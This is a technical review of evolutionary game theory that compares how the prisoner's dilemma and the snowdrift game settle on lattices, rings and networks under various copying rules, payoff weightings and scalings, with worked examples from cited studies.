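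A lattice can get close to the maximum payoff long before a single chessboard pattern covers it. The shortfall in payoff after a given number of sweeps hardly depends on the size of a large lattice, but the time until only one domain remains grows as the square of the lattice's width, according to Szabó and Szolnoki.

The frozen case explains the irregular patterns that Sysi-Aho and colleagues saw when players switched only if they gained. On a straight boundary between two domains, a player has three neighbours making the opposite move and one making the same move, so it has no reason to change. Occasional mistakes let the boundary shift until one domain absorbs the other.

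Mistakes may not be the whole explanation, because the rule that froze also prohibited switches that left a player's payoff unchanged. A player with two cooperating neighbours earns 3 from either move. Such players are common at the corners of domains, and letting them switch freely could move the corners without anyone losing payoff. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of allowing switches between equal payoffs.

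Joint updating avoids freezing because two players can make a change that neither would make alone. On the ring of six, for example, with the snowdrift payoffs used here, players making their own best replies can get stuck with cooperators only at positions 1 and 4, for a total of 24. Players 2 and 3 then earn 5 each. If player 2 cooperates, it earns 4 and player 3 earns 10, so the pair gains 4 and the total rises to 30. Players 6 and 1 can then swap moves, so that 6 cooperates and 1 defects, which raises their combined payoff from 9 to 12. Cooperators and defectors now alternate around the ring, and the total reaches its maximum of 36.

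On the lattice, forbidding mistakes even made joint updating faster. Comparing its speed with that of own best replies is harder, because Szabó and colleagues write that they doubled K for joint updating to make the comparison fair, but the caption of the payoff graph gives K = 0.25 for both rules.

Noise speeds up convergence only up to a point. If K is very low, the mistakes that move boundaries under own best replies become too rare, and if K is too high, random changes destroy the chessboard as fast as it forms. In a game where players earn 1 for differing from a neighbour and 0 for matching, the upper limit for own best replies is exactly K = 1/ln(1 + √2), or about 1.13. Domains also grow more slowly near this limit.

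### Putting a weight on neighbours' payoffs

Szabó and Szolnoki replaced the pair with a single player who cares about all its neighbours. The player gives weight 1 − Q to its own payoff and weight Q to what its neighbours earn from playing with it. A selfish player has Q = 0, a "fraternal" player, who values both equally, has Q = 1/2, and a player with Q = 1 cares only about its neighbours' payoffs.

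This is equivalent to selfish players playing a game with a different payoff matrix:

| Own move | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | (1 − Q)S + QT |
| Defect | (1 − Q)T + QS | P |

R and P stay the same because two linked cooperators earn the same amount as each other, and so do two linked defectors. When a cooperator is linked to a defector, weighing the neighbour's payoff brings S and T closer together until they are equal at Q = 1/2.

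In the prisoner's dilemma used here, S becomes 5Q and T becomes 5 − 5Q. When Q passes 1/5, S rises above P and the players are in effect playing a snowdrift game. When Q passes 2/5, T also falls below R, and cooperating is the better reply whatever the neighbour does. In the snowdrift game, S becomes 1 + 4Q and T becomes 5 − 4Q, so cooperating is the better reply whatever the neighbour does only when Q is above 1/2.

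This gives the following outcomes on a square lattice at low but non-zero noise. The numbers are actual average payoffs per interaction, without any weighting.

| Weight Q | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | All defect; 1 | Chessboard; 3 |
| Between 1/5 and 2/5 | Chessboard; 2.5 | Chessboard; 3 |
| Between 2/5 and 1/2 | All cooperate; 3 | Chessboard; 3 |
| Above 1/2 | All cooperate; 3 | All cooperate; 3 |

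Concern for neighbours can therefore triple the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma but does not raise it in the snowdrift game, where selfish players already reach the maximum on this lattice. The snowdrift players need noise to reach it, because without noise they can get stuck at a lower payoff.

The weight also affects how long play takes to settle. When one move is always the better reply, each player needs to revise only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happens when Q is below 1/5 or above 2/5. Between these values, play settles only as chessboard domains slowly grow, so a little concern for neighbours raises players' payoffs but delays convergence.

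Joint updating has the same limits as Q = 1/5. A player deciding with one partner gives full weight to its own payoff and to that of one of its four neighbours, which amounts to a weight of 1/4 for each neighbour. Weights of 1 and 1/4 have the same ratio as 4/5 and 1/5.

### Why equal weights raise the total

At Q = 1/2, a player's utility is half the total that it and its neighbours earn on its links. When the player switches strategy, payoffs on all other links stay the same, so the change in its utility is half the change in the total payoff W. Any switch that increases the player's utility therefore also increases W.

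When players are selfish, the potential Φ can rise while the total payoff W falls. This cannot happen when players weigh their own and their neighbours' payoffs equally, because W/2 is then itself a potential. This holds on any network. With R = 1 and P = 0, the two games then differ only through S + T, because S and T enter W only as a sum.

With the original payoffs, a fraternal player in the prisoner's dilemma who switches to cooperation gains 1.5 for each defecting neighbour and 0.5 for each cooperating neighbour. Everyone therefore cooperates after revising once, which gives the highest total payoff. In the snowdrift game, the gains are 3 and 0, so a defector switches if it has at least one defecting neighbour and is indifferent otherwise. If players take turns and keep their move in a tie, no two defectors are linked after one round, and the total payoff is again at its maximum. Both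 results hold on any network.

Convergence to the highest total payoff can be harder when S + T is greater than 2R. Suppose we raise T to 7 in the snowdrift game on a ring of six, so that a CD link is worth 8 and a CC link 6. If the players form two pairs of cooperators separated by single defectors, the total is 44, compared with 48 if cooperators and defectors alternate, but any single switch would lower it. With equal weights, W never falls unless a player makes a mistake, but it may not reach its highest value. In Szabó and Szolnoki's simulations on a square lattice, noise let fraternal players escape such arrangements, and they reached the maximum total payoff in the low-noise limit.

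Giving neighbours' payoffs too much weight can also reduce the total payoff. With T = 7, players in a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors earn an average of 3.5 per interaction in the prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the snowdrift game. If Q is above 4/7 in the first game or 2/3 in the second, everyone cooperates and earns only 3.

At Q = 1, the weighting exchanges S and T. Szabó and Szolnoki note that this can create a dilemma in games that selfish players would handle well, which they call the "lovers' dilemma". They compare it to O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a husband sells his watch to buy combs for his wife, who has sold her hair to buy him a watch fob. The lovers' dilemma can't arise in the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game. In both, T is greater than P, so a player who cares only about its neighbours prefers to cooperate with defectors.

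### When selfish and fraternal players mix

In the Q model, all players give their neighbours' payoffs the same weight, so it can't show whether selfish players would drive out fraternal ones. *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó, 2013) lets players change their attitude as well as their move. Each player is either egoist (Q = 0) or fraternal (Q = 1/2). A randomly chosen player tries a random combination of move and attitude, and is more likely to adopt the combination the more it raises the player's utility.

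At low noise, both egoist and fraternal players survived. In snowdrift games and in prisoner's dilemmas with S > −T, egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators alternated in a chessboard pattern. Both games used here meet these conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this pattern gives an average payoff of 2.5 per interaction, compared with 1 if everyone is egoist and 3 if everyone is fraternal. In the snowdrift game, the average is 3 in all three cases.

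On this chessboard, each egoist defector in the prisoner's dilemma earns 20 from its four neighbours, and each fraternal cooperator earns nothing. The cooperators keep cooperating because they value each link at half of what the two players earn together, which is 2.5 per link and 10 in total. If one of them defected, its total would fall to 4.

Fraternal players therefore depend on utility comparisons to survive. If players chose their attitudes by comparing the payoffs they actually received, a cooperator earning 0 would do better to defect. The simulations show that fraternal attitudes can last among people who are satisfied with a shared gain, but not that they would survive natural selection based on individual payoffs.

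### Neighbours' payoffs as information for copying

In *Coveting thy neighbors fitness as a means to resolve social dilemmas* (2011), Wang, Murks and colleagues defined a player's fitness as a weighted sum of its own payoff and the average payoff of its neighbours. The higher of the two gets weight 0.5 + u and the lower gets 0.5 − u, where u is between 0 and 0.5. Each player compares its fitness with that of one random neighbour and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that neighbour.

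At u = 0, fitness is the plain average of the two amounts. This resembles the fraternal utility, but players copy a move because the players using it and those players' neighbours have done well, without considering how their own switch would affect anyone.

The rule can help cooperators because part of what they give to their neighbours counts towards their own fitness. Consider a lone cooperator with four neighbours, using the payoffs from earlier and u = 0:

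| Measure of success | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperator, neighbouring defector | Snowdrift game: cooperator, neighbouring defector |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0, 8 | 4, 5 |
| Average of own and neighbours' payoffs | 4, 5.5 | 4.5, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator still scores lower than the defector, but the gap is much smaller. In the snowdrift game, the cooperator now scores higher, so its neighbours are likely to copy it.

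Wang and colleagues simulated both games on square lattices with K = 0.1. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, cooperators survived up to T = 1.82 when u was 0 and up to T = 1.42 when u was 0.5. At T = 1.45, cooperation fell at first because scattered cooperators were easy to exploit. It then recovered to about half the population when u was 0, as cooperators formed clusters, but cooperators died out when u was 0.5.

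A lower u also increased cooperation in the snowdrift game, though usually by less than in the prisoner's dilemma. Having more neighbours made cooperators die out at a lower temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, but let them survive at a higher cost ratio in the snowdrift game. With four neighbours, u had an especially large effect on the cost ratio at which snowdrift cooperators died out, and this result remained unexplained.

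These simulations measured the share of cooperators, which does not determine the total payoff in either game. In the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.45, for example, when half the players cooperate, the average payoff per player per interaction can range from about 0.5, if cooperators and defectors form large separate clusters, to 0.725, if they alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

Wang, Perc and colleagues (2012) tested a rule called "local influence" in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*. Each player averages its own payoff with those of neighbours making the same move, then compares the result with the average for neighbours making the other move. It is more likely to switch if the other move has done better. Because payoffs are averaged, one very successful neighbour has less influence than under ordinary copying.

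The study covered only the prisoner's dilemma, in the donation-game form R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + r and P = r, where r is the cost-to-benefit ratio. At K = 0.1, local influence increased cooperation at every r where cooperators could survive. The paper explains this with a cross of five cooperators surrounded by defectors. A cooperator at a tip of the cross earns 1, while two of its defecting neighbours earn 2 + 4r and the third earns 1 + 4r, so under ordinary copying it is likely to switch to defection.

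Under local influence, the player at the tip also counts the payoff of the cooperator at the centre, which is 4. The average for cooperation is then 5/2 and the average for defection is 5/3 + 4r. Cooperation does better if r is less than 5/24, or about 0.21. This threshold closely matched the value of r at which cooperators died out in low-noise simulations.

The same test gives different results for the two games used here. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages at the tip are 7.5 for cooperation and 10.7 for defection, so the tip is likely to switch to defection. In the snowdrift game they are 9 and 8.3, so it is likely to keep cooperating. The test covers only one small cluster and doesn't predict how many snowdrift players would cooperate in the end.

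At K = 0.83, cooperators needed clusters averaging about 76 players to survive under ordinary copying, but only about 7 under local influence. Under local influence they also survived at r = 0.221, whereas under ordinary copying they were already close to dying out at r = 0.019.

Under ordinary copying, cooperators survived the highest costs when the noise level K was about 0.3, but under local influence an intermediate K was the worst for them. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing whole neighbourhoods connects players who share a neighbour, much as extra links between them would. Lattices that contain triangles of mutual neighbours also lack an intermediate noise level that is best for cooperation.

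This study also reported only cooperation, but here the total payoff follows directly from it, because the average payoff per interaction is r + (1 − r)x, where x is the share of cooperators. Local influence therefore raised the total at high costs, where it preserved some cooperators. At K = 0.83 and very low costs, it could reduce the total because some defectors often remained, whereas ordinary copying eliminated them.

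## How long does copying take to settle?

In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators approaches its final value at a similar speed in both games, but the time until one strategy disappears differs. Defectors take over quickly in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the snowdrift game cooperators and defectors coexist for a time that grows exponentially with the number of players. Networks can shorten this coexistence, prevent it or make it permanent.

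How long copying takes to settle depends on whether "settling" means reaching a steady share of cooperators, a static pattern or fixation. These often happen together in the prisoner's dilemma, because the steady share of cooperators is usually zero, but they can happen at very different times in the snowdrift game.

### Approaching the steady share

With the payoffs used here, the replicator equation gave rates of approach of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 in the snowdrift game. The rates for other payoffs follow in the same way. When cooperators are rare in the prisoner's dilemma, each earns about P − S less than a defector, so their share shrinks at the rate P − S. In the snowdrift game, the payoff difference is

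f_C − f_D = (S − P) − (T − R + S − P)x,

which is zero at the resting share x*. Close to that share, the remaining distance shrinks at the rate

x*(1 − x*)(T − R + S − P) = (T − R)(S − P) / (T − R + S − P).

If the games differ only by a swap of S and P, the snowdrift game's rate of convergence near equilibrium is the prisoner's dilemma rate multiplied by the share of defectors at the snowdrift equilibrium. Because that share is below one, the snowdrift game always converges more slowly near equilibrium.

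The snowdrift game does not necessarily take longer overall to settle, because its population may start closer to its resting share of cooperators. If half the players cooperate at the start, the equation gives 4.06 units of time for the prisoner's dilemma to come within one percentage point of its resting share, and 3.98 units for the snowdrift game.

On a network, the correction m from the replicator equation on graphs, which can be positive or negative, changes S to S + m and T to T − m. This alters both rates. With four neighbours per player and weak selection, they are:

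| Copying rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| Imitation | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| Death-birth | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Each rule has its own unit of time, so numbers can be compared only within a row. Under birth-death, the prisoner's dilemma settles six times as fast as the snowdrift game. Under death-birth, it settles more slowly than the snowdrift game, because clustering cancels half of the defectors' advantage.

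With three neighbours, the snowdrift game's convergence rate is zero under both birth-death and death-birth. The population still approaches full defection under birth-death and full cooperation under death-birth, but the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/(3t), where t is time. Getting within one percentage point takes about 33 time units.

### Waiting for one strategy to disappear

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, studied how long one strategy takes to replace another in a well-mixed population of N players, where one player revises at each step using the Fermi rule. If a single player introduces a strategy that always earns more, and that strategy takes over, this takes a number of steps proportional to N ln N in a large population, or about ln N revisions per player. In games where the two strategies can coexist, the time grows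 exponentially with N.

The settling time is exponential because payoffs push the snowdrift population back towards a mix of one cooperator in three. When cooperators are rarer than that, they earn more than defectors, so their number is more likely to rise than fall. Losing the last cooperator therefore takes a long series of changes in the less likely direction.

Under the Fermi rule, the chance of losing a cooperator, divided by the chance of gaining one, is about e^(−β(1 − 3x)) when a share x cooperate. Multiplying these ratios from x = 1/3 down to x = 0 gives e^(−βN/6), so the wait grows roughly as e^(βN/6). For other snowdrift payoffs, the exponent is

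βN(S − P)² / [2(S − P + T − R)].

With β = 1, this exponential factor is about 22,000 for 60 players and 490 million for 120. The factor for losing every defector is larger, e^(2βN/3), so a large snowdrift population almost always ends with everyone defecting and earning nothing. Until then, its players earn more on average than those in the prisoner's dilemma.

The games differ much less when selection is very weak. For a single defector among cooperators, Altrock and Traulsen's formulas give an average time until either strategy disappears of approximately

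2N·H(N − 1) + β(T − R)N²

in a large population, where H is the same sum of fractions as before. S and P do not appear, so swapping them makes almost no difference. This is because the lone defector usually disappears early, before defectors meet each other often.

If the defector's strategy does take over, the average time is approximately

2N(N − 1) + β(T + S − R − P)N(N² + N − 6)/18.

The term in brackets is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the snowdrift game. With N = 100 and β = 0.001, selection lengthens the takeover by about 0.28% in the first game and 0.85% in the second, compared with copying that ignores payoffs. So a small advantage slows a successful takeover even in the prisoner's dilemma. The defectors' advantage falls from 2 to 1 as they become common, so they gain speed mostly at the start and lose it later. Under stronger selection, the takeover is faster than it is when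 copying ignores payoffs.

### When the mix never ends

Under the replicator rule, where players never copy someone who earned less, cooperators and defectors can coexist permanently in the snowdrift game. Cooper and colleagues prove that on a complete graph of n players who all revise at the same time, the number of cooperators gets close to its balance point in time proportional to log n. If the balance point is a whole number, the population soon reaches it exactly and never changes again.

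With the snowdrift payoffs used here, the balance point is (n − 3)/3 cooperators, which is a whole number whenever n is a multiple of 3. For example, if 9 of 30 players cooperate, each cooperator earns 8·3 + 21·1 = 45 and each defector earns 9·5 = 45, so no player has a reason to copy another.

With 31 players, the balance point is 9⅓ cooperators, so the number of cooperators keeps moving around it. Fixation then requires all the remaining cooperators or defectors to switch in the same generation, and the expected wait is at least exponential in n. If these players revised one at a time, they could never reach fixation, because every change would move the number of cooperators towards the balance point or just past it.

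Copying can take so long to settle that simulations easily stop too early to show it. Cooper and colleagues ran snowdrift games on complete graphs of 100 players for 10,000 generations, and none reached a steady state. They point out that earlier simulation studies wrongly concluded that cooperation and defection coexist forever.

### Fast endings and standoffs on a ring

On a ring, the replicator rule removes the long wait. A cooperator at the end of a row of cooperators earns R + S, and the defector facing it earns T + P if its other neighbour also defects. The cooperator earns 3 and the defector 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, and they earn 4 and 5 in the snowdrift game. A defector between two cooperators earns even more. In both games, cooperators therefore copy defectors but never the reverse, so everyone ends up defecting.

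The time depends on the longest row of cooperators at the start, because all rows shrink at once. If each player starts with a random move, the longest row has a length proportional to log n, and so does the time to universal defection. (Cooper and colleagues' formal theorem states a looser limit, proportional to n, but their summary gives log n.)

The payoff gap at the end of a row of cooperators is 1 in the snowdrift game and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. With the model's copying probabilities, a row surrounded by many defectors loses an average of 0.1 players per generation in the snowdrift game and 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma. A row of ten cooperators therefore lasts about 90 generations in the snowdrift game and about 30 in the prisoner's dilemma. The snowdrift players take longer to reach an outcome that pays 0 per interaction instead of 1.

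Other snowdrift payoffs lead to full cooperation when R + S is greater than T + P, or b/c is more than 3/2 in the cost-sharing game. Cooper and colleagues prove that copying then settles in time at most proportional to n, provided the ring starts with a long enough row of cooperators (four is always enough).

A small ring with few cooperators may contain no such rows. In simulations of 100 players with payoffs that did not let a lone cooperator spread, about 40% of runs quickly ended in full defection when 10% of players cooperated at the start. When 25% did, more than 98% of runs ended in full cooperation.

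If R + S equals T + P, the border between cooperators and defectors cannot move. Lowering T from 5 to 4 in the snowdrift game makes the two sums equal. On a ring of six with three adjacent cooperators and three adjacent defectors, the players on both sides of each border then earn 4, so no one switches and the total payoff stays at 22, compared with 36 under full cooperation.

From a random start, the players reach a standoff in a time proportional to log n. Lone cooperators disappear and one or two neighbours copy each lone defector, which leaves rows of at least two players. Near the standoff, the rows still shrink or grow, but slowly. This standoff is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma because T > R and P > S, so T + P always exceeds R + S.

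### The same ring under other copying rules

Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, worked out how long defection takes to replace cooperation on a ring, starting from a single defector, under death-birth and birth-death updating. They set a player's fitness to e^(β × payoff) and let β grow without limit, so that the higher earner always wins a direct competition. They measured time in steps of one replacement each.

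Under death-birth, the defectors form one row, which can grow only when a cooperator beside it gives up its move. A defector earning T + P then competes with a cooperator earning 2R for the empty place. Defectors can therefore take over if T + P > 2R. How long they take depends on what happens when a defector at the end of the row gives up its own move:

- If 2P > R + S, the defector behind it wins the place, so a row of two or more never shrinks. It needs about N steps forward and waits about N/2 replacements for each, so the takeover takes about N²/2 replacements.
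- If 2P < R + S, the neighbouring cooperator wins, and a row of three or more is as likely to shrink as to grow. Its length wanders, and the takeover takes about N³/4 replacements.

In the snowdrift game, R and S both exceed P, so the second case always applies. In the donation game, defectors can take over only if b < 2c, and then the first case applies.

Altrock and colleagues checked the formulas with 10,000 successful takeovers for each case on a ring of ten players. Their prisoner's dilemma was a donation game with b = 8 and c = 5.

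| Game and rule | Predicted time | Simulated average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, death-birth | 48.3 | 48.4 | 15.5 |
| Snowdrift, death-birth | 223.3 | 218.1 | 168.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, birth-death | 17 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
| Snowdrift, birth-death | 17 | 17.0 | 4.0 |

If players ignored payoffs, a successful takeover on this ring would take 165 replacements on average. Death-birth is therefore much faster than random copying in this prisoner's dilemma and slower in the snowdrift game. The snowdrift time still grows only as the cube of N, whereas in a well-mixed population the corresponding time grows without limit as selection strengthens.

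The birth-death time is 2N − 3 in both games. The highest earners in the population are the defectors at the ends of the row, and one of them always reproduces. Half the time its copy replaces a cooperator, and half the time another defector. This speed depends on the whole population competing to reproduce, as it does under birth-death.

The matrices used here do not meet the condition T + P > 2R. In the snowdrift game, T + P is 5 and 2R is 6. Under either rule, a lone defector can gain one defecting neighbour, but the pair then neither grows nor shrinks. In the prisoner's dilemma, T + P and 2R are both 6, so a border defector and the competing cooperator have equal fitness. Working through the two rules with these payoffs, and again with T raised to 7, gives the following results for a defector that gets past the first step:

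| Rule and temptation | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, T = 5 | A short row of defectors persists for a time that grows like N·2^N | Two defectors remain forever |
| Birth-death, T = 5 | All defect after about N²/2 replacements | Two defectors remain forever |
| Death-birth, T = 7 | All defect after about N³/4 replacements | All defect after about N³/4 replacements |
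| Birth-death, T = 7 | All defect after 2N − 3 replacements | All defect after 2N − 3 replacements |

Under death-birth with T = 5, the prisoner's dilemma is the game that takes exponentially long to settle. A row of three or more defectors is twice as likely to shrink as to grow, but a row of two cannot shrink. The row averages three players, and eliminating cooperation on a ring of 20 takes about 3.9 million replacements. A slightly lower T would freeze the row at two defectors, as in the snowdrift game, so the exponential wait depends on an exact tie.

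Players on the frozen snowdrift ring earn nearly the maximum total payoff, because only the link between the two defectors gives a payoff of 0. On a ring of 100, they average 2.97 per interaction. Under the replicator rule, the same players on the same ring all end up defecting and earn 0. The outcomes differ because the replicator rule compares a border cooperator with the defector facing it, while death-birth often compares that defector with a cooperator one place further back, who has two cooperating neighbours and earns more.

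### Networks with hubs

In *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, Assaf and Mobilia (2012) studied how long snowdrift games on scale-free networks take to reach fixation. The share of players with degree k in such a network is proportional to k^(−ν), so a smaller ν means larger hubs. At each step, a random link is drawn. If it joins a cooperator and a defector, one of them copies the other's strategy, and the player with lower fitness is more likely to copy.

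Under weak selection of strength s, the logarithm of the fixation time grows with the number of players N as follows:

| Exponent ν | Logarithm of fixation time is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Above 4 | sN, as on a complete graph |
| 4 | sN / ln N |
| 3.5 | sN^0.8 |
| 3 | s√N·ln N |
| 2.5 | sN^(1/3) |

With ν = 2.5, making the network eight times as large only doubles the logarithm of the fixation time, whereas on a complete graph it multiplies the logarithm by eight. Assaf and Mobilia call this slower growth a "stretched exponential". Their simulations, with 400 to 4,000 players, matched this growth for ν = 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

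Hubs have this effect because they have many links, so a change in one hub's strategy affects many other players. Chance therefore shifts the network's mix as much as it would in a much smaller network. Hubs also strengthen the pull of payoffs towards the mix, which alone would make it last longer, but the smaller effective size outweighs this when ν is below 4. The network then reaches its mix sooner and leaves it sooner. Assaf and Mobilia found the same kind of growth under several other copying rules.

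Faster fixation can reduce the total payoff collected over time. When the balance point is below one half, as it is here, fixation usually means full defection. Snowdrift players on a network with large hubs would then spend less time in a mix of strategies that gives them a positive payoff and more time with a payoff of zero.

### A steady share with restless players

Individuals can keep switching strategies after the share of cooperators has settled. In a large well-mixed snowdrift population at equilibrium, with a third of the players cooperating, a revising player meets someone with the other strategy with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Both earn the same on average, so under the Fermi rule the player copies with probability 1/2. About 22% of revisions therefore change a player's strategy, although the share of cooperators and the average payoff barely move.

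Grilo and Correia measured this turnover on networks of 2,500 players in *Instability in Spatial Evolutionary Games*. They ran each simulation for 900 rounds, then recorded over the next 100 the proportion of revisions that changed a player's strategy. By then the share of cooperators was stable, with a standard deviation that rarely exceeded one percentage point. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma, with S = P = 0.

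Each player weighted its own strategy and its neighbours' strategies by their average payoffs, each raised to the power 1/K. At K = 0, the player always copied whoever had the highest payoff. At K = 1, its chance of adopting a strategy was proportional to the payoffs of the players using it. Grilo and Correia also varied the proportion of players who revised their strategies in the same round.

With K at or near 0, the effect of revising together depended on the game:

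| Network | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice with eight neighbours, or with a few links rewired | Less switching when fewer players revise together | No consistent pattern |
| Random network | Less switching when fewer players revise together | Less switching when fewer players revise together |
| Scale-free network | Less switching when fewer players revise together | Slightly more switching at first, then less |

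As K approached 1, the order of revision stopped mattering. Turnover then depended almost entirely on the share of cooperators and was highest when they made up about half the population. A player can copy a different strategy only from a neighbour who uses it, and links between cooperators and defectors are most common near an even split.

Players switched strategies more often in the snowdrift game overall. Grilo and Correia suggest this is because its smaller, looser clusters leave more links between cooperators and defectors. Shortcuts across the lattice increased switching in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a network with many shortcuts can therefore have a steady share of cooperators even while its players switch more often than those on a regular lattice.

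### Revising after only a few games

The long-lived snowdrift mix also requires players to collect enough payoffs before anyone copies. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez let a set number of random pairs play between replacements in a well-mixed population of 100. Their snowdrift game had T = 1.8, R = 1, S = 0.2 and P = 0.01, which gives a balance point of about 19% cooperators.

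With 100 games between replacements, the population stayed near this balance for a long time from every starting share tested. With ten games, the mix moved towards fewer cooperators. With five, there was no lasting mix, and the population drifted towards full defection.

If only one game takes place between replacements, R and P have no effect on which strategy spreads. Two players with the same strategy collect all the payoff in that round, whatever its size, so their strategy is certain to reproduce. Payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector, and the defector then earns more in both games. Very frequent copying therefore removes the advantage that rare cooperators usually have over defectors in the snowdrift game. Adding a fixed amount to everyone's fitness did not change this unless the amount was large enough to make the game almost irrelevant.

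### Copying strategies for repeated games

So far, players have copied a single move. They can reach much higher payoffs if they play the same partner many times and copy rules for responding to earlier rounds. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated this in a well-mixed population. In each generation, every player chose a random partner for an infinitely repeated game. Each player then either adopted a new random strategy or used the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy a random member of the population.

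After a million generations, strategies that used the last two rounds reached the maximum average payoff in all 289 games tested, including both prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games. These tests used 1,000 players, a 1% chance of a new strategy and moderately strong selection. Players settled on full cooperation when S + T was less than 2R and on taking turns when it was more.

Strategies based only on the last round also succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma, but failed in many snowdrift games. When S + T exceeds 2R, two players can earn the maximum by swapping roles every round or by holding the same roles for long periods. Random starting strategies tended to lead towards holding. Less efficient versions of holding then replaced the efficient one, and players who swapped roles could not invade. Nowak calls this the "Hold-trap".

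The trap appeared only when S was greater than R, which is possible only under a broader definition of the snowdrift game than T > R > S > P.

Nowak reports the payoffs reached but not the time taken to reach them, so these results do not show whether one game converges faster than the other. For donation games, Nowak writes that maximum payoff is possible in principle whenever the cost is below the benefit, but that convergence "could become very long" as the cost approaches the benefit.

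New strategies also keep arriving, so the population never reaches fixation. In the donation game, it can move back and forth between cooperation and defection. When new strategies are rare, defection lasts a long time, until a group of players appears who cooperate only with those who cooperate in return. Such groups appear sooner when new strategies arrive more often. In large populations, frequent new strategies also maintain a variety of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors can exploit.

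When the cost was about 95% of the benefit, the median payoff rose with population size, from 54% of the maximum with 100 players to 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Players met and copied others from the whole population, so these simulations do not show whether players who meet and copy only their neighbours would do as well.

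## Which differences between the games come from the way payoffs are scaled, counted or measured?

Multiplying every payoff by the same number, or adding the same number to each, keeps the payoff order that separates the prisoner's dilemma from the snowdrift game. It can still change how fast players settle, and sometimes which strategy wins. Doubling every payoff can speed up copying. If some players have more neighbours than others, adding 1 to every payoff can make players copy a strategy they would otherwise abandon. Some reported differences between the two games may therefore come from how the payoffs were scaled or shifted.

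### Multiplying every payoff

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which reply is best, so players who make best replies without mistakes take the same steps. Under the Fermi rule, however, the chance of copying depends on β times the payoff difference, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. If β is 1, doubling the payoffs raises the chance of copying a neighbour who had earned 1 more from 73% to 88%, and lowers the chance of copying one who had earned 1 less from 27% to 12%.

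The scale of the payoffs can greatly affect convergence time. For 60 well-mixed snowdrift players with β = 1, doubling every payoff raises the exponential factor in the fixation time from about 22,000 to about 490 million.

Some copying rules are unaffected when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, an online textbook chapter, describes one named after Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco. It divides the payoff difference between two players by the range of the matrix (its highest entry minus its lowest) and by the larger of their degrees. Doubling the payoffs doubles both the difference and the range, so the probability of copying stays the same. Scale also has no effect when players copy neighbours with probability proportional to payoff, but adding a constant to every payoff weakens selection. For example, if two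 neighbours earn 5 and 1, their chances of being copied are in a ratio of 5 to 1, and adding 10 to both payoffs changes this to 15 to 11.

If all players have the same number of neighbours, the rules respond as follows:

| Update rule | Doubling every payoff | Adding 10 to every payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply without mistakes | No effect | No effect |
| Imitating the best neighbour | No effect | No effect |
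| Fermi rule | Same as doubling β | No effect |
| Copying in proportion to payoff | No effect | Weaker selection |
| Santos-Pacheco rule | No effect | No effect |

Converting the two games to the T–S plane, where R = 1 and P = 0, divides payoff differences by 2 in the prisoner's dilemma used here and by 3 in the snowdrift game. Using the same β for both then means weaker selection in the snowdrift game. With the original payoffs, the replicator equation gives rates of approach of 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 2/3 for the snowdrift game, so the prisoner's dilemma settles 1.5 times as fast. After the conversion, the rates are 1/2 and 2/9, and it settles 2.25 times as fast.

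Adding neighbours can also strengthen selection when payoffs are summed. A player's summed payoff is its average payoff times its number of neighbours, so a given difference in average payoffs produces twice the difference in summed payoffs on a lattice with eight neighbours as on one with four. Comparing the two lattices at the same β therefore mixes the effect of extra neighbours with that of stronger selection.

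### One parameter or two

In the usual one-parameter snowdrift game, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r. Raising the temptation to defect therefore always lowers the payoff for cooperating with a defector by the same amount. This leaves out most snowdrift games, including many with the same well-mixed equilibrium. In each of the three games below, R = 1, P = 0 and a third of a well-mixed population cooperates at equilibrium:

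| T | S | Best profile on an even ring | Well-mixed rate of approach | Cooperators under death-birth, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 1/6 | Full cooperation | 1/9 | 100% |
| 5/3 | 1/3 | Full cooperation and alternation tie | 2/9 | 70% |
| 2 | 1/2 | Alternation | 1/3 | 57% |

Only the middle game is on the one-parameter line. The last column uses Ohtsuki and Nowak's death-birth correction for weak selection.

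*Analyzing phase diagrams and phase transitions in networked competing populations* (2011) varies the two payoffs independently in a snowdrift game on several networks. This reveals whole boundaries between regions where everyone uses the same strategy and a region where both strategies survive, whereas varying a single parameter shows only isolated transition points. The study also derives formulas for these boundaries.

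On one regular network, changing a single payoff in one direction took the population from a single strategy to a mix and then back to a single strategy. A study that changes both payoffs together can miss this pattern because it tests different combinations of the two payoffs.

Many studies of the prisoner's dilemma also vary only one parameter, T. They use the weak prisoner's dilemma, where a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing by cooperating.

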